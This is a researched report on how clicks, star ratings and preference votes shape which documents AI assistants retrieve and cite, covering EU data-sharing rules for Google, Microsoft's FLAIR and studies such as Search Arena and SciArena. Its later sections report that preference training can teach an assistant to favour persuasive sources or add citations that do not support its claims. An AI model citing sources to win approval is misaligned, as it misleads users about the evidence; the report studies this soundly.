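| Unique queries lost to the main privacy filter | 90–100% | 10–20% |

Clicks are much easier to interpret with the details of each search. If a rival knows which results appeared and in what order, it can compare the clicked result with those above it, the method that worked best in the Cornell experiments. With only an average rank and a click total, it can't tell which results a person passed over.

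The Commission gives an example of how click data can mislead when it leaves out advertisements. The abbreviation "odm" can refer to hockey results or to a type of manufacturer. Suppose 70% of users click a sponsored hockey result, 10% click an ordinary hockey link and 20% click an ordinary manufacturer link. A rival that saw only the ordinary links would conclude that most people wanted manufacturers, when 80% wanted hockey. Google will therefore have to include advertisements and how people interacted with them in the data it shares, but not the advertisers' web addresses.

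The Commission defines dwell time as the time a user spends reviewing the results after a query. Companies that might use the data rated its importance 4.2 out of 5. The Commission argues that dwell time may be the best available sign of satisfaction when Google answers a question on the results page, because the user may have no reason to click. But users may also linger on an answer because it is confusing, and someone who reads a wrong vitamin D dose with interest would look satisfied in the data.

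Google's existing dataset included searches that produced AI Overviews. The Commission added AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, though Google will share only the first query of each session. The Commission also decided that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, is a way of using Google Search, but it put off the question of how to share Gemini's data because of the way Gemini processes it internally. For now, rivals will receive no data on how people use Gemini.

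The provider of a chatbot that searches the web can apply for the data if it has at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of search service there or, if it is a newer company, more than €50 million in investment. Google must deliver the data in daily batches, and each recipient can have access for up to five years. The minimum delay of seven days gives Google time to process and anonymize the data, but it also means the data won't help an assistant rank pages about breaking news.

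The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), a set of questions and answers, lists improving an assistant's grounding among the permitted uses of the shared click data. Recipients may not train general-purpose AI models on the data or use it to systematically replicate Google's results. A company could therefore use the clicks to improve the system that chooses pages for its chatbot, but not to train the general language model that writes the answer.

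### Google's objections

Google argued that chatbots are not search engines and should not receive the data. It classed them as virtual assistants, which people use for different purposes, and claimed that they can't handle searches for a particular website. The Commission replied that the legal definition of a search engine covers any service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, whatever form the results take. It added that chatbots do link to particular sites.

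In April 2026 Google also submitted a paper in which it argued that the law does not require it to support grounding for generative AI. The Commission replied that grounding is a search function because the component of an assistant that finds and ranks pages does the same work as a traditional search engine. The Commission is right about the technology, since that component determines whether the model sees the vitamin D guideline or the thread, but this does not settle whether the law covers it.

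Google also objected that detailed data would let rivals copy the output of its algorithms and take advantage of its investment. The Commission found no basis in Article 6(11) for limiting the data on those grounds, but it made some concessions to Google, including the minimum delay and the removal of advertisers' addresses.

Privacy is the most serious dispute, because a search query can reveal who typed it even without a name attached. Google wanted to release only queries that many people had typed in identical form. The Commission's method instead checks each part of a query. Google must list the words, names, addresses and similar items that more than 50 signed-in users have searched for in 13 months. It can release a query only if every part is on the list and the query is not unusually long for its language. Google could release "Vitamin D winter how much do people take", but not the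 same query with a rare surname added. Google must also remove account details and exact times, and place each search in a group of at least 1,000 users with the same language, location and type of device.

The length limit excludes roughly the longest 5% of unique queries. Google told the US court that people ask longer questions in AI Mode than in ordinary search, so the limit will probably exclude more AI Mode questions. The shared data may therefore be weakest for the long, specific queries that assistants often write.

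Google reported that its engineers had identified several people in under two hours using the Commission's draft rules. The Commission replied that Google had picked worst cases, had not shown that it could find a chosen person or identify people in large numbers, and had tested without the security controls that recipients must have. Two outside experts working for the Commission tried to link separate queries by the same person. For queries on a similar topic in a group of 1,000, they were right as little as 10% of the time, and for unrelated queries they did little better than chance. However, Google found that their report gave the success rate for very similar queries in groups of 5,000 as 20%, when it was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical error that did not affect the findings.

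These tests don't settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about what counts as anonymous. Google says the data must be practically impossible to trace to a person before it leaves the company. The Commission accepts a small remaining risk and relies on contracts, audits and a ban on re-identification to reduce it. If the EU's courts adopt Google's standard, the dataset will probably lose many of its rare queries, which smaller search engines say they need most.

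### The two appeals

Google appealed the Commission's decision to the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, on September 29, 2026. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's objection to sharing people's private search history "without sufficient anonymization". *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026) reports that Google also asked for interim measures, which would suspend the order while the case continues. As of early December 2026, no ruling on the appeal or the interim measures had been reported. Unless the court suspends the order, Google must start sharing data in January 2027, the date given in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (European Commission, 2026).

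In the United States, Google filed notice of its appeal against the remedies on January 16, 2026, and the Justice Department has also appealed. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to prioritize the case so it could hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026. So at the start of December, judges in both places had yet to decide whether the data-sharing orders would stand.

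### Would shared logs make assistants trust the same pages?

If several companies learn from Google's clicks, their assistants might retrieve the same pages. A vitamin D thread that became popular with Google's users could then rank higher in the results of assistants those people had never used. Nobody has observed this, and Europe's main program for sharing click data has not yet begun.

Sharing Google's click data with rivals could make their search results more like Google's. Google's expert witness in the US case, Professor Allan, testified that a competitor could fine-tune a language model on the shared data to "mimic Google's ranking". The EU's ban on replicating results would rule out the crudest copying, but the program is meant to let recipients learn from the clicks. Those clicks also reflect Google's earlier choices about which pages to show. A recipient can correct for a result's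 position on the page, but it can't learn whether people would have clicked a page that Google never showed them. Rivals can also use the data to find pages missing from their own indexes, which would make the companies' pools of candidate pages more similar even if each company ranked them differently.

However, Google will not hand over a ready-made ranking. Each recipient must build its own index and ranking system, decide how much weight to give clicks, and combine them with its own data. Allan said he was not claiming that a competitor could match Google's quality, and the US court considered the fear that competitors would mimic Google overstated. The anonymization, the delay and the missing popularity and quality scores make close imitation harder. A company could also use the clicks to learn what people mean by a query, then rank official guidance first for medical questions.

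Sharing Google's click data could make assistants' sources more varied. Most of Google's challengers currently depend at least partly on results from a larger search engine, and two assistants that buy results from the same engine receive much the same ranking. Click data could help these companies replace those results with their own. The Commission's decision mentions one unnamed company that is building a search engine to answer about 80% of its traffic from its own index. If it succeeds, the pages its users see will depend less on another company's ranking, even if its own ranking is partly based on Google's click data.

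The effect of sharing the data probably depends on what a company used before. If it replaces purchased Google results with its own ranking, its results may become less like Google's, while a company that already has an independent ranking may see its results become more like Google's. Assistants' search results differed widely in the donated conversations, so they could converge. Researchers could test for convergence by giving several assistants the same questions before and after sharing begins and measuring how many retrieved pages they have in common. They would need to include assistants that don't receive the data, because companies may change their search systems for other reasons at the same time.

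## How does a rating change which documents a workplace assistant retrieves?

Microsoft has published how much a rating changes which documents an assistant for its own engineers retrieves, but Google has not done the same for clicks and Gemini. Microsoft's assistant learns from ratings through a system called FLAIR and is built on DECO, a framework that dozens of Microsoft teams have used to create chatbots. According to *DECO* (Zhu, Demarne and colleagues, 2024), engineers use these chatbots to search troubleshooting guides, records of past incidents and code, often while on call to fix a fault.

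### What FLAIR stores

An engineer can give an answer one to five stars. The stars are for the whole answer, but DECO tells its language model to list the documents it used, and FLAIR attaches the rating to those documents. It stores each rating as a triplet:

(q, d, s)

In each triplet, q is the past question, d is the document, and s is the signal, which ranges from −1 to +1. An answer that cited three guides would produce three triplets, even if only one guide caused the problem.

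FLAIR splits long documents into chunks and retrieves each one separately, but a rating applies to the whole document. Zhang and colleagues reason that if the most relevant chunk was useful, the document probably was too. Rating the whole document also keeps the rating valid when someone adds or moves a paragraph. But one badly written paragraph can count against the rest of a good document.

Only 2.4% of questions about Azure SQL Database and 4.4% of those about Microsoft Fabric have ratings, so FLAIR adds artificial signals. For each chunk, a language model writes five questions that the chunk can answer, and FLAIR stores each question with a signal of +1 for that chunk.

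### From a rating to a vote

When a new question arrives, FLAIR runs several searches, some by exact words and some by meaning, and pools the results. It then gives each chunk two scores. The relevance score depends on the chunk's rank in each list of results:

relevance = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

A chunk that came first in one list and fourth in another would score 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.032. This score ignores ratings.

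The second score, the vote, depends only on the stored signals. FLAIR represents the new question and each past question as lists of numbers and calculates the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It converts the cosine to a similarity score:

similarity = 1 / (2 − cosine)

FLAIR ignores a rating if this score is below a threshold, T. With T = 0.75, a past question needs a cosine similarity of at least about 0.667 for its rating to count. A rating that barely passes still counts three-quarters as much as a rating on an identical question.

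The vote is the average of the ratings that pass, each multiplied by its similarity score:

vote(d) = (1/n) × Σ similarityᵢ × sᵢ

Here n is the number of ratings that pass. If none pass, the vote is 0. DECO supplies both the user's question and a rewritten version, so in practice FLAIR compares both with each past question and averages over all the matches.

FLAIR then removes every chunk with a negative vote and sorts the rest by vote, from highest to lowest. It uses relevance only to order chunks with the same vote. It also limits how many chunks with the same vote it keeps, so that one long document can't fill the list. If too few chunks are left, it searches again for more.

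### One thumbs-down and one thumbs-up

Suppose the health insurer from the vitamin D example uses this design for its guideline, forum thread and company blog. To keep the arithmetic simple, a thumbs-up is +1, a thumbs-down is −1, T is 0.75, each question has only one version and there are no artificial signals.

A customer asks about winter doses and gets a correct answer from the guideline, but finds it curt and gives it a thumbs-down. The next customer asks a similar question, with a cosine of 0.9 to the first. The similarity score is 1/(2 − 0.9) = 0.909, so the guideline's vote is −0.909 and FLAIR removes it, however relevant it is. The thread and the blog have no ratings, so their votes are 0 and FLAIR keeps them.

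Suppose the guideline also had an earlier thumbs-up, on a question closer to the new one, with a cosine of 0.95. That rating has a similarity score of 0.952, so the vote becomes (0.952 − 0.909)/2, or about +0.02, which is enough to put the guideline above every unrated document. If the cosine for the thumbs-up had been 0.89, the vote would have been −0.004 and FLAIR would have removed the guideline.

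The thumbs-up has to come before the thumbs-down takes effect. After that, FLAIR excludes the guideline from its answer to any question this close to the new one, because that question is also close enough to the one with the thumbs-down. Customers who ask such questions can then no longer rate the guideline.

Because the vote is an average, the number of ratings hardly matters. Nine thumbs-ups and one thumbs-down, all with a cosine of 0.95, give a vote of 0.762. A single thumbs-up with a cosine of 0.7 gives 0.769 and ranks higher. Averaging stops a document from rising just because many people have rated it, but it also makes one person's opinion count as much as ten people's agreement.

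Microsoft's full system is less sensitive to a single rating than this example because of its artificial questions. If two of those questions each had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the new question, the guideline's vote after the lone thumbs-down would be (0.833 + 0.833 − 0.909)/3 = 0.25, so the guideline would stay.

### Results in simulation

Zhang and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of use with documents about Azure SQL Database, for a total of 6,000 questions. Each round had 10 new questions and 20 repeated ones. A language model had written each question from a particular document, so the researchers knew which document the search should find. The simulated user gave five stars if the search found that document and one star if it didn't.

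| | Repeated questions: right document found | New questions: right document found | Repeated questions: in the top three | New questions: in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 60.6% | 61.0% | 41.1% | 40.3% |
| Artificial signals only | 71.5% | 71.8% | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| User ratings only (T = 0.75) | 78.3% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 39.8% |
| Both | 82.9% | 79.2% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Ratings greatly improved search results for repeated questions. For new questions, they helped the search find the right document more often, but only far down the list. The right document was in the top ten for 57.8% of new questions with ordinary search and 57.6% with user ratings. Almost all the improvement in the top three for new questions came from the artificial signals, which no user had provided. Ratings would therefore mainly affect repeated questions in an assistant that passes only a few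 passages to its model.

### Results on real questions

The researchers also tested FLAIR on questions that Microsoft's engineers had asked. For questions that the assistant had previously answered well, ordinary search found 62% of the right documents in its top three results for 23 Azure questions and 56% for 103 Fabric questions. With ratings, it found 100% for Azure and 99% for Fabric. Zhang and colleagues call this unsurprising, because FLAIR already had ratings for these questions.

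Another test used 48 Azure and 180 Fabric questions whose answers had received one or two stars. When FLAIR searched again, it returned almost none of the same documents. A low rating can therefore strongly affect retrieval, but nobody knew the right documents for these questions, so the replacements may have been no better.

Ratings on one question also improved retrieval for similar questions. On 55 Azure and 255 Fabric questions that had no rating but resembled a highly rated one, FLAIR found more of the right documents than ordinary search, and T = 0.75 worked best. For thousands of questions unlike any other in the data, thresholds between 0.45 and 0.65 changed the results more than thresholds between 0.75 and 0.95, which kept them close to those of ordinary search. This is expected because T = 0.45 accepts cosines as low as −0.22, so it uses ratings from questions that have little to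 do with the new one.

These results depend on which documents counted as correct. For real questions, a correct document was any that the assistant had cited in its earlier answer. If the assistant cited an outdated guide and an engineer gave the answer five stars, the test would count FLAIR as fully correct for retrieving that guide again. In the simulation, the ratings were always based on the known correct document. Neither test included people who gave wrong ratings, whether by mistake or on purpose.

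### What a low rating is about

DECO's records suggest that mistaken ratings are a realistic concern. Zhu and colleagues compared users' ratings with a language model's ratings on 54 questions and found a correlation of only 0.35. They reviewed the answers and found many that experts considered inaccurate but non-experts found plausible because the errors were subtle. An engineer working outside their specialty could therefore reward a document that contributed to a wrong answer.

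Users can also give a low rating for reasons unrelated to the documents. Of the lowest-rated answers, 44% had a documentation problem, usually that the assistant had found nothing relevant. In written comments on the others, users complained about missing functions, such as the ability to run code, and about off-topic replies. If such an answer cited a document, the low rating would still count against that document.

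Argonne National Laboratory, a US research center, has an assistant that answers questions from people who use its supercomputers. When an answer is weak, the laboratory tries to find the cause before changing anything. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) point out in *AskALCF* that a single quality score can show that an answer is weak but not who should fix it. Their system therefore checks whether the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question and, if they didn't, whether any document in the collection did. If the search missed information that was in the collection, retrieval is at fault. If the information wasn't there, someone needs to write it. If the model had enough information and still got the answer wrong, the fault probably lies with the model. The system checks separately for broken tools and bad instructions.

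Jiang and colleagues applied this method to 2,174 answers. After they improved it with experts' help, the share of answers it couldn't diagnose fell from 41.4% to 14.2%. Its diagnoses matched experts' on 123 of 150 answers. If the model misread a correct vitamin D guideline, researchers using this method would try to fix the model, while FLAIR would demote the guideline. But this method is slower, because experts must approve each repair. By publication, the researchers had tested repairs only offline, and no approved change had reached the live document collection.

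### The case for FLAIR

FLAIR is better suited to engineers than to an insurer's customers, because engineers can often test an answer before they rate it. Zhang and colleagues describe their limited feedback from experts as invaluable, and argue that low ratings are especially informative because they show where ordinary search confuses similar documents.

FLAIR also favours recent ratings, keeping only the latest six of each document for Azure SQL Database and the latest 18 for Microsoft Fabric, so old complaints eventually disappear. But if engineers rate 2.4% of answers, about 250 answers must cite a document before it receives six new ratings. A mistaken rating of a rarely used guide could therefore keep counting for years, especially if the rating keeps the guide out of answers.

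The design also means that Microsoft doesn't have to retrain a model whenever a document changes, and that its staff can trace a surprising ranking to past questions and ratings. The ratings have also helped people improve the documents, because patterns in the rankings exposed outdated guides, disputed content and missing details over time. These patterns are useful even when FLAIR flags the wrong document, because an engineer can check it and see that it is fine.

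### Workplace search that learns from clicks

Clicks are much more plentiful than ratings, and Google uses them in Cloud Search, a search engine for companies' own files. The clicks affect an assistant only if a company connects it to Cloud Search. Google's *Using document popularity in Cloud Search rankings* (2022) announced that documents clicked by many users would rank higher. *Improve search results with Personalization Boost and Click Boost for Cloud Search* (2023) added boosts for documents that the same user had clicked before or that others had clicked for similar queries. Both features were on by default.

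Like FLAIR, the click boost applies past behaviour to similar queries. FLAIR also removes documents that have negative votes, but Google describes only boosts. A document that nobody clicks may rank lower, but it can still appear. The popularity boost could favour an old travel policy that employees have opened for years over a new one that few have seen. Google's current developer guide, *Improve search quality*, describes popularity as based on recent queries, which should help the new policy rise in the rankings once people find it.

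The guide also describes ways for companies to counter the effect of popularity. They can give each document a quality score between 0 and 1, for example to promote benefits information written by the human resources department. They can also rank older documents lower, give a trusted source more weight, and limit how many results come from one source. But the guide also explains how to rank documents with more votes higher. It describes a setting that turns off personalization but no setting that turns off the use of popularity.

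FLAIR can act on a single rating, but Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant and search product for companies, needs far more data before it learns from users. According to Google's *About user events*, companies that build their own apps on it need at least 250,000 document views and 100,000 searches before the search system adapts to "overall user trends". If 500 employees each viewed ten documents a day, they would reach 250,000 views in 50 working days.

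However, these minimums apply to the app as a whole, not to each document or query. An app with 250,000 views may have only three views of a guide to obscure software, and Google doesn't say how much influence those three would have. A large total makes general patterns more reliable but doesn't guarantee good evidence about rare questions.

### Tests with imperfect feedback

Other researchers have tested what happens when feedback is unreliable. Amendola and colleagues propose embedding surgery, a method that corrects meaning-based search by directly changing the numbers that represent a document. When a user clicks a result, the method treats it as better than the result just above it and changes both documents' numbers as little as possible so that the clicked one scores slightly higher.

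In the earlier two-number example, with the vitamin D query at (0.9, 0.4), the guideline (0.8, 0.2) scored 0.80 and the forum thread (0.6, 0.6) scored 0.78. After one click on the thread, the method would change the guideline's numbers to about (0.786, 0.194) and the thread's to about (0.614, 0.606). Their scores would then be 0.785 and 0.795, so the thread would rank first. The change would also affect both documents' scores for other queries, because each document has only one set of numbers.

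Amendola and colleagues measured ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant results near the top. On a set of difficult questions, 1,000 clicks by a simulated user who always judged relevance correctly raised the score from 0.377 to 0.454. On two other sets, users who made some mistakes helped almost as much as users who made none. Users who clicked nearly at random helped little but did no statistically significant harm. However, the researchers excluded position bias by assuming that users examined all 20 results equally. The simulated users' mistakes were also random, so these tests don't cover cases where most users make the same mistake.

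In *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bang, Yang and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) test how quickly a correction to a wrong answer takes effect and how well it carries over to similar questions. Their system, PatchRAG, stores the original question, the corrected answer and a supporting passage. When a similar question arrives, it gives the model the correction along with the question, so the model doesn't need retraining. Across three standard sets of questions, correct feedback raised PatchRAG's average score from 52.6 to 62.3. A method that retrained the model raised the score from 52.5 to 57.3 and took longer.

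They then made the feedback worse. In the table below, the supporting passage is always one that the system found itself.

| Feedback | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before expert feedback | 36.2 | 76.8 | 44.8 |
| All answers correct | 49.2 | 81.6 | 52.5 |
| 25% wrong | 48.7 | 81.0 | 49.9 |
| 50% wrong | 44.1 | 78.0 | 42.6 |
| 75% wrong | 37.2 | 74.8 | 32.5 |
| No answer given | 33.2 | 77.2 | 37.1 |
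| Right and wrong answers both stored | 43.9 | 78.2 | 42.4 |

PatchRAG still worked well when a quarter of the corrections were wrong. When half were wrong, it still did better than before on two sets of questions but worse on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Feedback that didn't include an answer made results worse on two of the three sets. PatchRAG needs the right answer, which a thumbs-down doesn't provide. These tests used a small model and feedback written to match the test questions, so the percentages may not apply to a workplace assistant.

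### Turning corrections into documents

Intel has tried using employees' written comments with an internal assistant. In *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback*, Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues (2026) collected 210 comments that employees had left during one year after disliking an answer about wireless technology. They reworded 80 of the original questions and asked them again. The system found a relevant comment for 76 questions (95%) but used it in only 61% of its answers. In one case, an employee had explained that a manufacturer used only two of three models, and the assistant still listed all three. Pelc and colleagues note that the system gives every comment equal weight, however old it is and however much its author knows.

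The company Mosaic AI goes further by turning corrections into new documents. *Iterate Until Retrieved* (Hazoom, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes two assistants that it runs for other companies, one for chat and one for support tickets. A language model first checks whether a piece of feedback contains a reusable fact. In a sample of 5,000 pieces, 42.3% of the feedback about the chat assistant did, compared with 21.5% for the support-ticket assistant. FLAIR would still use feedback without such a fact to promote or demote documents if it received that feedback as star ratings.

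When feedback does contain a fact, the system leaves the original documents unchanged and writes a short entry, such as a note that only one type of user can reset other people's passwords in a certain version of the software. By default, an administrator or another responsible person at the customer company must approve the entry, which gives them a chance to catch a confident user's mistake before it reaches others. Companies can instead choose to publish entries automatically.

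A new entry has to compete with a median of about 450,000 existing documents, so the system tests it with several versions of the original question and rewrites the entry if the search fails to find it. On 110 similar questions from real users, this raised the share of searches that found the entry from 52.3% to 77.3%. On 1,400 random questions, the search returned a new entry for only 20, and all 20 were about the subject of the correction.

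Hazoom and colleagues also ran a live experiment, hiding the entries from a random 20% of users for five days. On questions likely to need an entry, those users became 11.44% less likely to give a thumbs-up, relative to the trend among other users. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.055), and it measured user satisfaction rather than the correctness of the answers.

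## How do ratings of whole answers teach a model what to cite?

Microsoft's FLAIR links each star rating to the documents behind the answer. In preference tuning, the training data show which answer people liked but don't link that choice to particular documents. Training makes the model's answers more like the chosen ones, including in how they cite sources.

### The credit problem

An assistant might write two answers to the vitamin D question, a long, warm one that cites the forum thread and a short, brisk one that cites the health agency's guideline. A user picks the first. The user may have preferred its tone, length, personal stories or higher dose, and may not have opened either link. The company stores only the question, the two answers and the choice. Working out which part of the answer led to the choice is a credit assignment problem.

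A small calculation shows how sources can get credit they did not earn. Suppose raters care only about warmth and choose the warmer answer 70% of the time. In 80% of pairs the warmer answer cites the thread and the cooler one cites the guideline, and in the other 20% it is the reverse. The answer that cites the thread then wins this share of comparisons:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

Answers that cite the thread win 62% of the time, although no rater gave any weight to sources. A reward model can separate the effect of tone from the effect of the source if its training data include enough pairs in which the warm answer cites the guideline, because the answer citing the guideline wins 70% of those. If warm answers always cite the thread, more data of the same kind won't separate the two effects, and training could favour the thread even in brisk answers.

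For *WebGPT* (2021), an early assistant that cited web pages, OpenAI trained a language model to answer questions using a web browser. Paid contractors supplied demonstrations and compared answers. The WebGPT paper discusses the risk that a model trained this way will choose sources because raters find them convincing. For a question about vitamin D dosage, a confidently worded page with one clear number might convince more raters than a guideline full of qualifications, especially since most people who ask about a dose can't tell whether the answer is right.

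Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that many projects don't tell raters what makes one answer better than another, particularly when the raters are experts. These projects rely on the reward model to infer the criteria from the raters' choices.

### From choices to odds

Researchers usually analyze such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a strength, s, and calculates the probability that A beats B from the difference:

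P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The same relationship is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. The odds that A beats B are e^(s_A − s_B), so if the two assistants are equally strong, the odds are 1 and each has a 50% chance of winning.

To study citations, researchers add a term for how the two answers differ:

log-odds that A wins = (s_A − s_B) + β × x

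Here x is the difference in some feature, such as the number of citations, and β is its coefficient. Each additional unit of x multiplies the odds of winning by e^β. If β is 0.209, one unit multiplies the odds by 1.23, which raises an even chance of winning to 55.2%. The effect in percentage points depends on the starting chance. For an assistant that already wins 80% of the time, the same unit raises the odds from 4 to 4.93 and the chance of winning to 83.1%.

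Engineers commonly train reward models with the same formula. They replace the two strengths with the reward model's scores for the two answers, then adjust the model until it assigns a high probability to the choices people made. The formula has no separate term for sources. A citation habit raises an answer's score if it helps predict that people will choose that answer, whether or not it makes the answer more reliable.

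### What voters preferred in Search Arena

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents the first large-scale set of votes on assistants that search the web. From March 18 to May 8, 2025, visitors to the site Chatbot Arena could ask two anonymous assistants a question and see their answers side by side, with clickable citations. They could vote for either answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad. The researchers gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries, covering 13 models from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. They randomized which answer appeared on the left. They also varied the citation format, but this had no significant effect on the votes.

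The table converts the main coefficients into odds. The last column shows the chance that an answer with one more unit of the feature beats an otherwise equal rival.

| Feature | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Winning chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 1.40 | 58.3% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 1.23 | 55.2% |
| Technology sites cited | 0.073 | 1.08 | 51.8% |
| Community sites and blogs cited | 0.061 | 1.06 | 51.5% |
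| Social media cited | 0.057 | 1.06 | 51.4% |
| Wikipedia cited | −0.071 | 0.93 | 48.2% |
| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.285 | 1.33 | 57.1% |
| Claims to which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.273 | 1.31 | 56.8% |

The coefficient of 0.209 means that answers with more citations tended to win. This pattern was strongest when people asked for analysis, and it was not significant when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. Miroyan and colleagues normalized (rescaled) the differences between answers before fitting the model, so a unit is not one citation or one word. A developer therefore can't use the coefficient to work out how much a sixth link would help an answer that already has five.

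The type of source cited mattered much less than the number of sources. If an answer had an even chance of winning, a one-unit increase in the measure of Wikipedia citations lowered that chance by less than two percentage points. A difference that small might still affect a model during training, because training repeatedly favours the higher-scoring answer, but Miroyan and colleagues did not train a model on the votes.

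The researchers read some of the losing answers that cited Wikipedia and suggest two reasons for the negative coefficient. The articles were often too long and broad for the question, and some questions needed more recent information. In one example about sports news, the winning answer cited a news outlet's sports pages, which had more recent facts. Raters who marked down Wikipedia for these reasons were judging it sensibly. But a model that learned from them to cite Wikipedia less in general would also cite it less on questions where an encyclopedia is a good choice.

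The categories are also rough. "Wikipedia" includes wikiHow, a site of how-to guides. The community category includes Reddit, Quora, Substack and domains with "blog" in their names, so it could include both the vitamin D thread and the supplement company's blog. The preference for technology sites, including GitHub and Stack Overflow, may reflect what people asked about. Technology comparisons were the largest topic among the English prompts, at 22%, and for a programming question, a thread in which someone has tested the fix may well be the best source available. Health was among the smaller topics, so these votes are weak evidence that people prefer forums for medical advice.

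### Citations that don't support the claim

The last two rows of the table come from a closer analysis of about 800 conversations. Miroyan and colleagues downloaded the cited pages and used a Gemini model to split each answer into claims, each paired with its citation. The model then labeled the cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked a subset of these labels.

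Voters favoured answers with more supported claims, and favoured answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly. The number of contradicted claims had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway users. If so, a reward model trained on such votes would reward an assistant for linking to a guideline beside a dose that does not appear in it.

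The analysis is correlational, so it can't establish that the irrelevant links caused the wins. An answer with many claims is likely to have more citations of every kind, and people may have liked how much it covered. Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge that coverage and accuracy may be related to the number of citations, and they leave that analysis to future work. Some of the "irrelevant" citations also pointed to pages that nearly supported the claim, but the answer inferred slightly more than the page said. A controlled test would show people the same answer with and without its irrelevant links.

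### How far votes follow accuracy

Three expert annotators reviewed 100 of the votes and agreed with the user 68% of the time, leaving out ties. Guessing would give 50%, so the votes were not random. Some disagreement is natural because only the user knows what they wanted.

Another test hid the links to remove the influence of visible citations. It compared a Gemini model with web search to the same model without it, in the ordinary chat section of the site. Over 544 comparisons, users showed no significant overall preference, but on factual questions they preferred the version that had searched (p = 0.012). So people can reward better information even when they see no links.

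But ranking the models by votes gave a very different order from ranking them by factual accuracy. Miroyan and colleagues gave the models 500 short questions from SimpleQA, a test with known answers. GPT-4o mini with search got 91.2% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro with search got 90.6%. In Search Arena, GPT-4o mini won 29.3% of its comparisons and Gemini won 66.7%. The gap was just as wide among questions that asked for facts or summaries. Real questions may be harder than SimpleQA's, and Gemini may have handled them better. Still, such a large difference in votes between two models that were almost equally accurate on the test shows that votes depend on much besides factual accuracy.

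### Researchers who preferred fewer citations

Hou and colleagues reached a different result with votes from scientists. Most of their data come from *SciArena* (2025), a platform modelled on Chatbot Arena. Researchers using SciArena ask about the scientific literature and choose between two long answers with citations. Hou and colleagues analyzed 12,249 choices, excluding ties, from 102 researchers comparing 23 models.

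They separated two properties that Search Arena's main measure runs together. One is the number of citations, counting repeats. The other is their diversity, which they measured with Shannon entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In this formula, pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2. If three of the four go to the same paper, the diversity falls to 0.81.

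The units also differ from Search Arena's. Hou and colleagues report the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for a difference of one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical gap between two answers. More diverse citations raised the chance by 1.78 points, an effect that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). A larger number of citations lowered it by 3.55 points, a clear effect (p < 0.001). The age of the cited papers made no significant difference.

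A second dataset, ResearchQA, showed effects in the same directions, with +11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for number. The sizes are uncertain because it contains only 169 usable comparisons, all between the same two models. Its raters, who had doctorates or were studying for them, also penalized answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, an effect of −10.1 points.

### Why the two studies disagree

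Part of the conflict may come from what each study counted. Miroyan and colleagues describe their measure both as the number of citations and as the number of cited sources. The analysis of SciArena holds diversity constant while the number of citations rises, which mostly means citing the same papers again. Both findings could be right if readers like eight links to eight pages but dislike eight references to two papers.

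The studies also handled length differently. Long answers tend to have more citations, and Search Arena's voters liked long answers. Miroyan and colleagues appear to have estimated the effect of citation count without adjusting for length, so their estimate of 0.209 may partly reflect voters' preference for longer answers. Hou and colleagues adjusted for length and for how much unique content each answer had.

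In Search Arena, each assistant ran its own search, so an answer with more citations may have come from a better search. For example, a Perplexity model won 57.6% of its comparisons at the medium search setting and 63.9% when set to retrieve more material. In SciArena, both models worked from the same retrieved papers, so differences in their citations did not come from differences in search.

The raters and the citation format also differed. The scientists read citations as part of their work and could look up the sources. SciArena's answers cite papers by author and year in the middle of the sentence, so a string of four names interrupts the reading more than small clickable links do. Hou and colleagues mention the extra mental effort of reading citations as one way they can affect a reader. No experiment has yet varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.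 A company that trains on ratings therefore can't assume that people always like citations. The same training method could teach an assistant to add links or to drop them, depending on who votes and what they vote on.

### When a model does the rating

Companies often have a language model do some of the rating, because experts are slow and expensive. Hou and colleagues had four open-weight models judge the SciArena answers, including Skywork, which its developers had trained as a judge. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points per standard deviation. Values in parentheses are not statistically significant.

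| Judge | More diverse citations | More citations | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.78 | −3.55 | (−1.21) |
| Llama | +7.47 | −2.07 | +10.13 |
| Gemma | +5.15 | (+1.41) | +11.07 |
| Qwen | +6.18 | (−0.44) | +9.35 |
| Skywork | +7.04 | −12.82 | (−0.04) |

All four models rewarded diverse citations more than the researchers did, although none of the models could open a source. Three strongly favoured longer answers, for which the researchers showed no reliable preference. Training an assistant on Skywork's judgments would teach it to cite sparingly, but training it on Gemma's would not. The company behind either assistant could loosely say that it had learned from judgments like those of human experts.

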